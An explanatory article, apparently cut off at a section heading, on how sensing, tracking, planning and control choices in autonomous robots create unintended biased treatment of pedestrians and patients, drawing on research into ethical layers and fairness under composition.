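# Indirect values in autonomous robots: how sensing, planning and control can bias ethical decisions unintentionally

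## How a robot reaches a decision and what an indirect value is

An autonomous robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them without a person directing each move. Self-driving cars, pavement delivery robots and warehouse vehicles are examples. These robots slow down for some people, pass others closely, and serve some requests before others. Engineers seldom write this behaviour down as decisions about people. It follows from the combination of sensor positions, detection thresholds and scoring formulas they choose. An indirect value is a consistent tendency of a whole robot to favour or disfavour some people or interests. The robot's technical parts or their combination produce this tendency, and nobody chose it as an ethical policy.

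According to AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025), developers typically optimise today's self-driving cars and delivery robots for safety and efficiency and leave conflicts between values implicit, whereas human drivers weigh such conflicts all the time. Winfield and Jirotka argued in *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence* (2018) that driverless cars and care robots make decisions with ethical consequences even if nobody designed them to. Trials of car autopilots had already led to several fatal accidents by then. In their view, all autonomous systems arguably reflect the values of their designers or, more worryingly, of their training data. A robot's tendencies can also come from a setting that expresses nobody's values, such as a threshold that an engineer copied from a manual.

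### From sensor signal to motor command

Most robots divide the work among subsystems, parts with their own tasks. When the output of one subsystem is the input of the next, engineers call the arrangement a pipeline. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement as a cycle of seeing, thinking and acting. Perception turns sensor signals into a description of the surroundings. The planner generates possible paths or actions and selects one. The controller turns the selection into forces, speeds and braking.

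A hypothetical knee-high delivery robot is carrying groceries along a pavement behind an older man who walks slowly with a stick. Its camera sits at the top of its body, 40 centimetres above the ground, so a bin or a parked pram hides much of the street. The camera sends images to a detector, usually a neural network trained on labelled pictures, which gives each object a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1. An engineer has chosen the confidence threshold and the list of classes, and both choices affect people. With a threshold of 0.6, the robot rarely brakes for shadows, but it misses a person whose outline typically scores 0.55. If the classes are "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "car", none of them fits someone on a mobility scooter, and the robot may treat that person as a small vehicle.

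The standard measure of this kind of failure is the miss rate, the share of people present whom a detector fails to report. If 100 people pass and the detector reports 92 of them, the miss rate is 8 per cent. Engineers can compute it separately for children and adults, or for people with and without a walking aid.

Next, the robot links detections across successive images so that it can recognise them as the same person. To avoid reacting to false detections, a tracker may ignore an object until it has been detected in, say, three images in a row. Suppose the detector finds adults in 90 per cent of images and children in 80 per cent. If misses in successive images were independent, which they rarely are, the tracker would confirm 73 per cent of adults at the first opportunity but only 51 per cent of children, widening the gap from 10 points to 22. This hardly matters on an open pavement,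 where another chance comes a fraction of a second later, but it does matter when somebody steps out from behind a van.

The robot then predicts where each person will go. The simplest method assumes that people will keep moving in a straight line at their current speed, which works better for commuters than for toddlers or people who stop every few metres to rest.

The planner then compares paths with a cost function, a formula that scores each option, and picks the one with the lowest score. Suppose the score is the number of seconds lost plus *w* times a penalty for closeness to people. Squeezing past the man with the stick loses 2 seconds and carries a closeness penalty of 8, while staying behind him loses 12 seconds and carries no penalty. With *w* at 1, squeezing past scores 10 and staying behind scores 12, so the robot overtakes. Staying behind a brisk walker would lose only 4 seconds,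 so the robot waits. The formula contains nothing about age, yet it leads the robot to pass close to slow walkers but not brisk ones. With *w* at 1.5, squeezing past scores 14, so the robot waits behind both walkers and the groceries arrive later.

A weight that has nothing to do with ethics can matter just as much. In *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, Scheutz imagines a robot that finds a severely wounded person, and gives it two sets of action costs. The moral costs are the same in both, and only other costs, such as that of energy, differ. With one set the robot carries the person to hospital, while with the other it calls for help and waits because carrying the person would take too much energy. Adding moral costs to the calculation therefore doesn't settle how they should be weighed against the other costs.

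Some planners do not compute a score. In *Design for Values for Social Robot Architectures*, a 2018 conference paper, Dignum, Dignum and colleagues observed that robotics often leaves the choice between plans to the programmer, who may set priorities by the order of the plans in a file or fix an implicit criterion in advance, usually utility, resources or time. With file order, a robot on the pavement could rank "overtake" above "wait" because someone wrote it first. They grant that such methods usually work well for robots with a very limited task, but have doubts about using them for robots with several unrelated tasks, such as a companion for an elderly person, which has to balance the care plan against the user's privacy and freedom of choice.

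The last stage is the controller, which limits speed and braking. At 6 kilometres an hour, a robot that brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs about 1.4 metres to stop. Doubling the braking halves the distance, but it jolts the groceries and surprises anyone walking close by. Scheutz describes a hypothetical case, with existing warehouse robots in mind, in which a robot's obstacle avoidance makes it halt abruptly because a worker is near. The worker, who was about to dash past, runs into the robot and is injured because of a safety feature.

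This single chain is a simplification, because the robot's actions change what it senses next and its parts run at different speeds. In the textbook's example of a drone, object detection runs about 30 times a second, the path planner 10 times and the flight controller 200 times, while a three-dimensional map of the surroundings updates only about twice a second. On a delivery robot with similar timings, information that reached the planner only through the map could be half a second out of date. In that time a walker covers some 70 centimetres and a running child perhaps twice as much. Newer robots also replace parts of the pipeline with one learned model that maps sensor input directly to actions. Gammelli and colleagues point out that the functions remain even where the boundaries between them blur. But a threshold that an engineer could once look up and change may then exist only as a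 pattern in the model's parameters.

A detector's miss rate does not measure how the robot treats people, because many steps between the camera and the wheels also affect what the robot does. The outcome gap is the difference between groups in what the whole robot does to them, such as collision risk or waiting time. The robot behind the man with the stick, for example, detects him well but still passes him closely. Conversely, a detector that misses more children than adults might produce no gap in collisions if the robot moves slowly and a bumper sensor stops it for anyone. Theorists have also proved that components that each pass a fairness test can fail it when combined.

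### What an ethics module can correct

An obvious remedy is to add a component that judges the robot's options by stated ethical rules or by the harm it predicts. The best-documented example is the "ethical layer" from the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) added this layer to a conventional controller with three levels, for long-term goals, tasks and motor actions. The controller proposes a set of behaviours. The ethical layer simulates, from the current state of the world, how each behaviour would affect the robot and the human, and combines the results into a single desirability score. It then has the controller carry out or suppress each behaviour based on its score.

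A related experiment shows the machinery in detail. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, had two small humanoid robots play a game with two buttons, one right and one wrong. One robot stood in for a human who did not know which was which, and the other was the assistant. About once a second the assistant went through exactly five options: do nothing, walk to the left or the right button, or point to the left or the right button. For each option it predicted where both players would end up and scored the result for the human as

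*q* = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25))),

where *d* is the human's final distance from the wrong button. The score is about 0.08 on the button itself, 0.5 at a distance of 0.25 and 0.92 at 0.5, so it works almost like a switch. If the best and worst options differed by more than 0.2, the layer imposed the best one. The assistant duly waved its arms and pointed whenever the human headed the wrong way. Changing one line, so that the score counted the assistant's own result, produced a competitor that went for the right button itself. Putting a minus sign before the human's score produced a robot that pointed the human to the wrong one.

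To some extent, this supports the use of ethics modules. The evaluation determined what the robot did when the positions were known and the list included a good option. But the experimenters had supplied both. Four overhead cameras tracked reflective beads on the robots' helmets 30 times a second, so the assistant had no detector that could overlook a person. If the list had lacked the two pointing options, the assistant could not have told the human anything, however well it judged the other options. The layer also had technical settings of its own, such as the rule that the human's goal was whichever button lay closest to their line of travel. On a street, that method would misread the goal of a wheelchair user who heads away from the shop door to reach the ramp.

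The length of the list is a compromise. Vanderelst and Winfield recommended that an ethical layer evaluate only a few alternatives, so as not to slow the robot down, and cited research suggesting that people rarely consider more than two or three. This is sensible engineering, but it makes the step that chooses those alternatives more important. If a planner sorts paths by travel time and passes on only the five fastest, the path that keeps well clear of the man with the stick may never reach the ethical layer.

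In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues argued that an ethical component must be able to generate actions itself, since a robot that can only veto proposals cannot come to anyone's aid. They therefore added a planning module to the ethical layer. They also wrote the ethical rules as explicit logic and used a model checker, a program that examines every possible run of a system, to verify that the decisions obey Asimov's three laws of robotics. The verification covers only the choices the module makes from the information it has. They wrote that nobody can show that such an agent always does the right thing in an unpredictable world, only that it acts for the right reasons. If the perception system fails to report a pedestrian, the robot can make a decision that passes verification but endangers that person.

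Even with perfect rules and a full list of possible actions, outcomes may depend on other factors. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, describe an experiment in which a small wheeled robot simulated its available actions in order to keep another robot, standing in for a human, from falling into a hole. When a second "human" was present, the robot rescued at least one of them in about 58 per cent of runs (both in 9 per cent) and neither in the rest. Nothing in the rules favoured saving people in one run over another, so the difference presumably came from positions, timing and movement. The figures do not show whether one of the two "humans" fared consistently worse, which an indirect value would require.

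Recent designs still depend on perception. In *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots*, Reichert, Memon and colleagues (2026) built a module that decides whom a robot should help when several people want it at once, and tested it in simulation. Each user ranks from 1 to 5 how much precedence various conditions deserve, and the robot adds up the ranks of the conditions that apply to each person. In their example, the robot is guiding Alice, who has a small child and urgently needs a bathroom, when Bob, who is elderly, asks for the pharmacy. Alice's conditions total 8 (5 + 3) under Bob's own ranking, while his total 4, so the robot stays with her.

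Suppose Alice has declared neither condition and the sensors have detected neither. Bob's age then counts for 2 in Alice's ranking and nothing counts for her, so under the same acceptance rule the robot leaves her for Bob. The negotiation runs correctly in both cases. Reichert and colleagues acknowledge that information a user withholds may change the result. If the negotiation ends without agreement, the robot uses a default such as first come, first served, which favours people who can reach it quickly.

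### Three conditions and some awkward cases

A tendency in a robot's behavior is an indirect value if it meets three conditions. First, it appears consistently over many encounters of the same kind. Second, it affects people's interests, such as their safety, time, privacy or dignity. Third, nobody chose it as a policy about how to treat people. Somebody did choose the threshold and the weight, but as solutions to an engineering problem.

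A random fault does not meet the first condition. If a cable works loose and the delivery robot is blind for two seconds, whoever happens to be in front of it is in danger, which is a safety problem but not an indirect value. The fault does meet the condition if the cable works loose mainly on broken paving and broken paving is mainly in the poorer districts, because it then puts the same people at risk month after month.

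A deliberate trade-off fails the third condition, so it is not an indirect value. Suppose a company decides, after debate, that its robots will always wait behind people with walking aids, and accepts that deliveries will be later. Customers may object to this policy, but the company chose it knowingly. The same decision can still have effects that nobody considered. If the detector recognises sticks but not white canes, blind people who use white canes go without the protection, and that shortfall is an indirect value.

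The hardest case to classify is a known side effect that is left in place. Suppose tests show that a robot passes slow walkers too closely and an engineer files a report, but the fleet keeps running. Knowing about an effect is different from choosing it, so by the wording of the definition, the tendency remains an indirect value while the report sits unread. It becomes policy once someone with authority considers the close passes and decides they are acceptable. The definition does not clearly settle some cases in between, such as when a manager closes the report without comment. It does separate the question of where a tendency came from and the question of who is to blame. A company that leaves a known hazard alone may be more at fault than one that never discovered it, whether or not the hazard counts as an indirect value.

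### Related ideas

"Indirect value" is not a settled term in robotics or ethics, but several older ideas are similar. The closest is Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's account of bias in computer systems from the 1990s. They call a system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others, so neither a systematic error without an unfair result nor a single unfair result counts as bias. They distinguish three kinds of bias by origin. Preexisting bias comes from social institutions, practices and attitudes, as when training pictures show few wheelchair users because photographers took few pictures of them. Technical bias comes from the limits and workings of the technology, such as a camera at knee height. Emergent bias arises in use, as when a robot tuned on a university campus starts work outside a retirement home.

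All three can contribute to an indirect value, which differs from them in that it need not be unfair. For example, a robot that consistently gives extra room to people with large umbrellas, because its sensors register them as wide, has an indirect value that hardly anyone would object to. Because the definition leaves out fairness, an investigator can establish that a tendency exists before arguing about whether it is wrong.

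In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, the philosopher James Moor sorts machines by their relation to ethics. Ethical impact agents are those whose actions have ethical consequences, whether intended or not. Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into their design, usually for safety or security, like the devices that warn pilots when they fly too close to the ground. Explicit ethical agents can process ethical information and work out what to do. Full ethical agents can do this too, and have consciousness, intentionality and free will, as normal adult humans do.

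A delivery robot with obstacle avoidance is an implicit ethical agent, because its designers meant to protect people. They did not design it to pass close to the slow walker, so in that respect it is only an ethical impact agent. Adding an ethics module would make the robot more like an explicit ethical agent, but it would still tend to pass the slow walker closely. Moor also describes an imaginary program that has something very like an indirect value. It stores years as two digits, so it treats dates after 2000 as earlier than those of the late twentieth century. Without anyone having decided that it should, the program did good before the turn of the century and harm afterwards.

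An indirect value resembles indirect discrimination in law, in which a rule that does not mention a protected characteristic, such as age, sex, ethnicity or disability, puts people who have it at a disadvantage. The cost function that makes a robot squeeze past slow walkers has this structure, since slow walkers are disproportionately old or disabled. The two concepts overlap, but a company can discriminate indirectly through a rule it adopted deliberately, whereas a tendency deliberately adopted as policy is not an indirect value. An indirect value may also concern traits that no statute protects, such as wearing dark clothes. Finally, European law allows the defence that a rule is a proportionate means to a legitimate aim. No such defence applies to indirect values, because calling a tendency an indirect value does not imply that it is wrong.

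### Whether an unintended tendency is a value

Some philosophers would object to the word "value" here. Ibo van de Poel, who works on ethics and technology, holds that an artefact embodies a value only if its designers designed it for that value, its proper use serves that value, and these two facts are connected. A sea dike, for example, embodies safety. A badly made pacemaker does not embody well-being, because it fails to do what its designers intended. A bread knife does not embody killing, although people can kill with it, because nobody designed it for that. By this standard, "indirect value" is a contradiction in terms, because an indirect value is by definition one that nobody designed for.

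Van de Poel insists on intention because, without it, every possible misuse of an object would count as a value in the object, and the word "value" would lose its use. But killing with a bread knife requires a person who decides to kill, whereas the delivery robot makes its close pass again and again just by operating normally. The condition of consistency therefore excludes some of the cases that he uses intention to exclude. He considers a comparable case, a recommender system that systematically creates echo chambers although no designer wanted them, and concedes that it might seem mistaken to deny that the system embodies a disvalue. He answers that it fails to embody certain positive values.

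Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, give a different account, in which values rank options and so guide choice. An artificial agent, unlike a bridge, selects among options, which presupposes a ranking. A planner that regularly ranks the close pass above waiting fits this description, whatever its programmers intended. The account supports the idea of indirect values only partially, because Swoboda and Lauwaert also define a value as a state of affairs that someone believes to be good, and a cost function has no beliefs. They were also asking whether designers can give machines desirable values, and were not concerned with accidental rankings.

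The better reply to van de Poel is that the robot comes close beside the man with the stick every morning, and his complaint is equally good whether philosophers call the problem a disvalue, a bias or a missing positive value. Van de Poel's own account supports much the same conclusion. He argues that once a technology systematically produces something bad, its designers eventually become obliged to redesign it, and not having intended the result no longer excuses them. It remains unclear when that obligation begins, and a developer who never measures outcomes by group could put it off for a long time.

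## What theory shows about combining subsystems

A developer who wants to know whether a robot treats groups differently will probably test its parts first, because parts are easy to test. The developer can measure the detector's miss rate for each group and run the planner on recorded scenes. Even if every part passes, the whole robot may not. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) shows that a system made of fair parts can be unfair, and that parts that look unfair can sometimes combine into a fair system. Its examples come from advertising and college admissions, so the results need some adapting to apply to robots.

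### Definitions of fairness

Dwork and Ilvento work mainly with individual fairness, the principle that similar people should have similar chances. A metric *D* assigns each pair of people a distance between 0 (no relevant difference) and 1. A classifier that gives person *u* a favourable outcome with probability *p*(*u*) is fair if

|*p*(*u*) − *p*(*v*)| ≤ *D*(*u*, *v*)

for every pair *u* and *v*. If two pedestrians are 0.05 apart, the robot's chances of detecting them may differ by at most five percentage points. Somebody has to supply the metric, which is hard in hiring. It is easier in collision avoidance, where any two people at the same spot who move in the same way should arguably have a distance of zero, whatever their age or clothes. Dwork and Ilvento extend their results to conditional parity, a group definition. It requires people with the same relevant qualifications to have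 the same distribution of outcomes, whatever their protected characteristics.

*Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Strauss and colleagues, 2017) starts from equal opportunity, which requires that people who ought to receive a favourable outcome have the same chance of receiving it, whatever their group. For a pedestrian detector, these are the pedestrians who are actually present, so equal opportunity means equal miss rates across groups. The paper's own version, (1 + ε)-equal opportunity, compensates for known bias by requiring the minority's chance of the favourable outcome to be at least 1 + ε times the majority's. If ε is 0.1 and the majority's chance is 80 per cent, the minority's must be at least 88 per cent.

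*Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) applies individual fairness to the final result of a two-stage pipeline. The first stage selects a "cohort" of people, and the second scores each member. The pipeline is α-individually fair if the probability distributions of any two people's final results differ by at most α times *D*.

This leaves open whether to score people the first stage leaves out as zero or exclude them from the comparison. A robot's outcome gap has to include them, since a robot can hit someone it never detected. It is also unclear how to compare two distributions. Suppose a robot always passes one person at 70 centimetres, but passes another at 1 metre seven times in ten and brushes against them the other three times. The average clearance is 70 centimetres for both people. Dwork and colleagues therefore also define a stricter measure that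 compares the whole distributions.

### Two sensors with equal detection rates

Suppose a robot has two sensors, and each detects 80 per cent of the people in group A and 80 per cent of those in group B. Tested separately, neither sensor shows a bias between the groups. For group A, the sensors' errors are independent, because glare causes one sensor's errors and reflections cause the other's. For group B, both sensors miss the same people, perhaps because both depend on reflected light and people in group B wear dark coats.

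An engineer now has to write a fusion rule, which combines the two sensors' reports. If the robot accepts a report from either sensor, it misses a person in group A only when both sensors fail, which happens in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent of cases. It therefore detects 96 per cent of group A but only 80 per cent of group B, because the second sensor adds nothing for them. If the robot requires both reports, it detects 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of group A and 80 per cent of group B. The fusion rule determines which group is worse off, although the engineer probably chose it for another reason, such as how often the robot brakes for shadows.

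Real errors are likely to overlap only in part. If ρ is the correlation between the two sensors' errors for group B, from 0 to 1, the lenient rule detects 96 − 16ρ per cent of the group and the strict rule 64 + 16ρ per cent. Compared with independent errors, correlation therefore lowers the lenient rule's detection rate by 16ρ points and raises the strict rule's by the same amount. A developer cannot measure ρ by testing the sensors one at a time. Knowing only that each sensor detects 80 per cent of the group, the developer can conclude that the lenient rule will detect between 80 and 100 per cent and the strict rule between 60 and 80. To narrow these ranges, the developer has to test both sensors on the same people at the same moment.

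Dwork and Ilvento's calculations for combined classifiers assume that errors are independent. The example shows that if they are not, results can be unequal even when chances are exactly equal at every sensor.

### Repeated looks at the same person

Even when errors are independent, combining detection attempts can widen the gap between two groups' chances of being detected. A detector might find people in one group with probability *p* on each try and people in the other with probability *q*. If it gets two tries and needs only one success, the gap is multiplied by 2 − (*p* + *q*). If both tries must succeed, the gap is multiplied by *p* + *q*. Whether the gap shrinks or widens therefore depends on the rule and on how often the detector succeeds on a single try.

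Dwork and Ilvento give the example of two students whose chances of admission at any one college are 50 and 1 per cent. When both apply to two such colleges, their chances of at least one offer are 75 and about 2 per cent, so the gap between them grows from 49 points to 73. They also prove that if everyone already has at least an even chance of one success, adding another fair classifier that also gives everyone at least an even chance keeps the combination fair. This guarantee does not hold when every try must succeed. For example, chances of 90 and 50 per cent on one try become 81 and 25 per cent over two, and the gap grows from 40 points to 56.

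A tracker that waits for several detections in a row follows the stricter rule, which is why the delivery robot's tracker confirmed 73 per cent of adults but only 51 per cent of children at the first opportunity. Requiring only one detection in three images would confirm 99.9 per cent of adults and 99.2 per cent of children, assuming the same detection rates of 90 and 80 per cent per image and, again, independent errors. This would almost close the gap but cause more false alarms. If a shadow triggers the detector in 5 per cent of images, the lenient rule reacts to 14 per cent of shadows within three images, and the strict rule to one in 8,000.

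Since a tracker that keeps looking eventually confirms almost everybody, delay is a better measure than the share confirmed at the first opportunity. The average number of images until three successive detections is

1/*p* + 1/*p*² + 1/*p*³,

which gives 3.72 for adults and 4.77 for children. A car that takes ten images a second and drives at 10 metres a second travels one metre per image. On average it gets about one metre closer to the child before it reacts. A delivery robot at 6 kilometres an hour would lose only 17 centimetres. The averages also conceal the worst cases. After six images the car has covered about six metres, and its tracker has still not confirmed 5 per cent of the adults and 18 per cent of the children.

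Suppose instead that the errors are not independent, and the detector finds a given person either in every image or in none. The strict rule then confirms 90 per cent of adults and 80 per cent of children after three images. This 10-point gap is smaller than the 22 points above, but taking more images would not close it, because the detector keeps missing the same people. Real detectors presumably fall between this case and full independence.

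Group averages can hide such persistent misses. In another of Dwork and Ilvento's examples, everyone in one group has a 75 per cent chance of success. In the other group, half have a 100 per cent chance and half have 50, so the average is also 75. If people get two tries and need only one success, the rates become 93.75 and 87.5 per cent, so conditional parity holds for one try but not for two. Yet the second try brings individuals' chances closer together, so it does no harm by the standard of individual fairness. A developer who tests for conditional parity may therefore reach the opposite verdict from a colleague who tests for individual fairness.

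### Tasks that compete for the robot

Many robots can do only one thing at a time. Suppose a hospital robot escorts patients to physiotherapy and brings them water, and escorts always take priority. Anna and Ben each have a 0.8 probability of needing water on a given round. Anna needs an escort on half of the rounds and Ben on a tenth, because their treatments differ. The robot responds correctly to each need, so both services are fair by themselves. But because Anna needs more escorts, she gets water on 0.5 × 0.8 = 40 per cent of rounds, while Ben gets it on 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 per cent.

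Dwork and Ilvento prove that this problem doesn't depend on strict priority. For any two tasks with non-trivial metrics, there are classifiers that are fair separately but unfair when the tasks compete, whatever the rule for breaking ties. The theorem doesn't establish how common such classifiers are, but Dwork and Ilvento expect them to occur often in practice and cite studies of online advertising, where advertisers of household goods outbid employers for women's attention.

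Dwork and Ilvento also offer a remedy, RandomizeThenClassify. The system first picks a task at random, with the same odds for everyone, and then applies the fair classifier for that task. If the tasks are equally likely, Anna and Ben both get water on 40 per cent of rounds. However, Anna's escorts fall from 50 to 25 per cent of rounds and Ben's water falls from 72 to 40 per cent, so nobody is better off. Dwork and Ilvento acknowledge that the method reduces the total number of favourable outcomes. It may suit a robot that hands out leaflets, but a delivery robot has to watch for pedestrians while it makes its delivery, so it can't choose between the two at random.

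### When treatment depends on who else is present

In Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan's pipelines, the second stage compares people only with others in their cohort. Suppose the hospital robot picks one of two wards at random, collects the four open requests there and immediately serves the most urgent, drawing lots to break ties. On the geriatric ward all four requests are urgent, while on the surgical ward one is urgent and three are trivial. The first stage is fair because every patient has the same chance of a visit, and the second is fair within each ward because equally urgent requests have equal chances. Yet once the robot has arrived, an urgent request is certain to be served immediately on the surgical ward but has only a 25 per cent chance on the geriatric ward.

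When successive decisions about the same task ignore who else is present, fairness declines only gradually. But Dwork and colleagues show that in cohort pipelines, where outcomes depend on who else is in the group, two stages are enough to produce arbitrarily large unfairness. In one example, Alice and Frank are equally qualified employees on different teams. Alice, who has an equally good colleague on her team, receives 35 of its 100 bonus points, while Frank, the best on his team, receives 57. Dwork and colleagues also describe a company that places talented minority employees together so that they can support each other. These employees then compete for the same bonuses and earn less than equally talented colleagues elsewhere. The company did not intend this, so the case closely resembles an indirect value.

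A naive audit would miss the problem in the hospital because each stage passes its own test and the averages match: the robot immediately serves one in four requests on both wards. Dwork and colleagues conclude that audits of average cohort quality or average scores cannot uncover significant unfairness. They also show that a malicious designer could exploit this, for example by pairing minority employees with slightly better colleagues in teams of similar average quality.

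Averages over broad groups can similarly hide unequal treatment within those groups. Dwork and Ilvento describe an employer who notices that too few women see a job advertisement and bids more to reach women in general. The numbers of men and women who see it even out, but the extra views go to women without small children, because other advertisers still outbid the employer for new mothers. A robot developer could make the same mistake by tuning a detector until it finds older people as often as younger ones on average, while it still misses older people in wheelchairs.

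This limit applies to testing parts separately and to coarse averages, not to all testing. A test of the whole hospital robot that compared urgent requests across wards would reveal the gap. Dwork and colleagues accept that evaluating the pipeline as a unit would catch unfairness, although it may miss subtler problems, such as one person's result being certain while another's depends on chance. They also object that such a test gives little guidance on how to design any one component, and that the design then has to stay fixed, because changing a late stage makes the earlier result out of date.

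One approach is therefore to look for first stages that remain fair whatever permitted second stage follows. If the second stage ignores who else is in the cohort, any individually fair first stage will do. Otherwise, the first stage must give similar people similar chances of ending up in each kind of cohort. If the developers of the second stage state in advance how much a person's score may vary with the cohort, a first stage built to that limit stays fair for every scoring formula within it. For robots, this would let a supplier update a planner without another fairness analysis of the perception system, provided that the new planner kept to the limit. However, the proofs cover one selection followed by one score, whereas a robot on a pavement makes many of both every second.

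### Biases that cancel

Suppose a robot detects 90 per cent of the adults and 80 per cent of the children who want to cross in front of it, and gives way to 80 per cent of the adults and 90 per cent of the children it detects. Both subsystems treat the groups unequally, but overall the robot gives way to 72 per cent of each. If an engineer then improves the detector so that it finds 90 per cent of children, the overall figure for children rises to 81 per cent, which creates an outcome gap. Few people would object to this gap, but in other cases the same kind of repair could put the more vulnerable group at a disadvantage.

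Bower and colleagues identify three conditions for effects to multiply in this way. The first stage's rates must refer to people who deserve the final outcome, the second stage's rates must refer to those who passed the first, and nobody may receive the final outcome without passing the first stage. In their example, 90 majority and 10 minority applicants compete for 20 interviews and two jobs. The company first gives minority applicants three times the usual chance of an interview and then a third of the usual chance of a job. On average, it hires 1.8 majority and 0.2 minority applicants, in proportion to the number who applied.

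They consider the first condition the troublesome one, because the first stage may use a different standard from the last. An applicant can be right for the job but have a poor CV. Similarly, a developer may test a detector on everyone in view, while collisions depend on how well it detects people who step into the robot's path, often from behind something. Robots can also violate the last condition. A bumper sensor stops the robot for people the detector never reported, so multiplying the rates of the detector and planner would underestimate how often the robot stops. Without such a backup, a late stage can do little to correct an early one, since a planner cannot make the robot give way to somebody the detector missed.

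Biswas and Rajan (2021), in *Fair Preprocessing*, found biases cancelling each other out in real software. They studied 37 machine-learning pipelines that prepare data and then classify people, removing one preparation step at a time to see whose predictions changed. Without its two preparation steps, a pipeline that predicted credit risk gave women a favourable prediction 11.7 percentage points less often than men. With both steps, the difference was half a point in women's favour. Most of the change came from a step that kept only the six highest-scoring features, which has no obvious connection to gender. It turned 3.6 per cent of men's predictions from good to bad, compared with 1.1 per cent of women's.

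### Systems of several models

More recent experiments test combinations of language models, which exchange arguments as well as scores, so no simple formula predicts the result. In *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) had groups of three models debate whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars or was a bad credit risk. They measured bias mainly as the difference in accuracy between men and women. In one group, the models had gaps of 0.108 to 0.115 individually, and 0.133 or 0.136 after debating, depending on the form of debate. Another group did better than any of its members. The median group slightly reduced the gap, but in extreme cases debate increased a measure of bias up to tenfold. The income test used only 488 people, so a change of 0.02 may reflect a handful of them. The rare large increases are a stronger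 reason to evaluate such systems as a whole, as the paper advises.

In *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) secretly told models to favour female students in borderline cases when predicting who would fail mathematics. In their most elaborate pipeline, one model explained the data, another made a prediction, and a third acted as judge whenever that prediction disagreed with a conventional statistical one. For Gemini 3, biasing one model at a time shifted the results by 0.077, 0.103 and 0.008, or 0.188 in total, while biasing all three at once shifted them by 0.366. Wu and colleagues explain that the biased models caused more disagreements, which sent more cases to a biased judge. In this comparison, the combined effect exceeded the sum of the separate effects for only two of the five models tested and was smaller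 than the sum for the other three, although the paper presents such amplification as a general pattern.

Neither experiment involved a robot, and theory does little to help predict such results. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), researchers have a poor understanding of how the fairness guarantees of several AI systems combine, and small disadvantages can add up if each system treats the same people slightly worse. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) extends the point to the people and procedures around the software. For a delivery robot, these would include the staff who take over remotely when it gets stuck.

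### Robots that act again and again

The composition theorems describe classifiers that judge people and selection procedures that choose among them, but they contain no term for how a robot's actions change what it senses next. The car in the tracking example could halve its speed at the first unconfirmed detection. It would then cover half a metre per image, roughly halving the child's disadvantage. A robot can also make matters worse if steering around a confirmed adult turns its camera away from a child it has not yet confirmed.

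Nazarov, Quinn and colleagues (2025), in *humancompatible.interconnect*, extend fairness to such loops, including those with two AI systems in a row. They distinguish equal treatment, which concerns a single pass around the loop, from equal impact, which concerns the long-run average. For a delivery robot, equal treatment could mean that comparable customers have the same expected wait today. Equal impact would mean that their average waits converge to the same value regardless of the starting conditions.

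The second requirement can fail even if the first holds for a while. For example, a robot might learn to avoid a street because of roadworks in its first month and never discover that the street is clear again, so the street's residents wait longer indefinitely. Nazarov and colleagues use a mathematical condition called contraction on average, which rules this out. The condition holds if two copies of the system that start in different states and experience the same random events get closer, on average, by at least a fixed proportion at each step. The influence of the starting point then fades, and a unique long-run pattern exists. Their software estimates this proportion by simulation. They note that the continuity assumptions behind such proofs often fail when a system makes yes-or-no decisions, as a robot does when it decides whether to stop. Long-run averages also suit waiting times better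 than injuries, because a robot's later safety record doesn't help a pedestrian it hit in the first week.

Other recent papers propose different things for a controller or decision rule to equalise. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026) warns that selecting groups at equal rates can increase the differences between them when the decisions affect people's later circumstances. It therefore limits the difference that remains after the decision. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) separates fair actions from fair outcomes. For example, a robot that passes everyone at a distance of one metre treats them equally, but that distance may be enough for a sighted person and frightening for a blind one. *Fairness-aware design of nudging policies under stochasticity and prejudices* (2026) includes both kinds of fairness in a controller's cost function, with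 one term for equal resources and another for equal results. That controller encourages people to adopt an innovation, but a robot's planner could use similar terms.

A thesis on autonomous systems, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), proposes "fairness shields" that limit the difference between groups' outcomes over a sequence of decisions while interfering with those decisions as little as possible. A shield counts how many people from each group have been considered and how many have received the favourable decision, and keeps the difference within the limit at the end of a set period. This could work for a robot that allocates deliveries among registered customers. A robot on a street would have to recognise each person's group, and its counts would omit everyone its detector had missed.

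## Tests of perception: who the robot fails to see

Researchers audit a detector to find out whom it misses. They take street photographs that already have a hand-drawn box around every pedestrian, and label each pedestrian by group, such as child or adult. Then they run the detector and compare its boxes with the hand-drawn ones. Two boxes usually count as a match if the area they share is at least 50 per cent of the total area they cover. If the detector's box leaves out the lowest 40 per cent of a woman's body but otherwise matches the hand-drawn box, the overlap is 60 per cent and she counts as found. Under a stricter requirement of 75 per cent, she counts as missed.

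A detector may miss one group more often than another for reasons that have little to do with the trait that defines the groups. If most of the children in the photographs are walking in crowds and most of the adults are alone, the detector will probably miss more children because the crowds partly hide them. Careful researchers therefore repeat the comparison among people who appear at a similar size, in similar light or with nothing in front of them.

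### Posture and hidden legs

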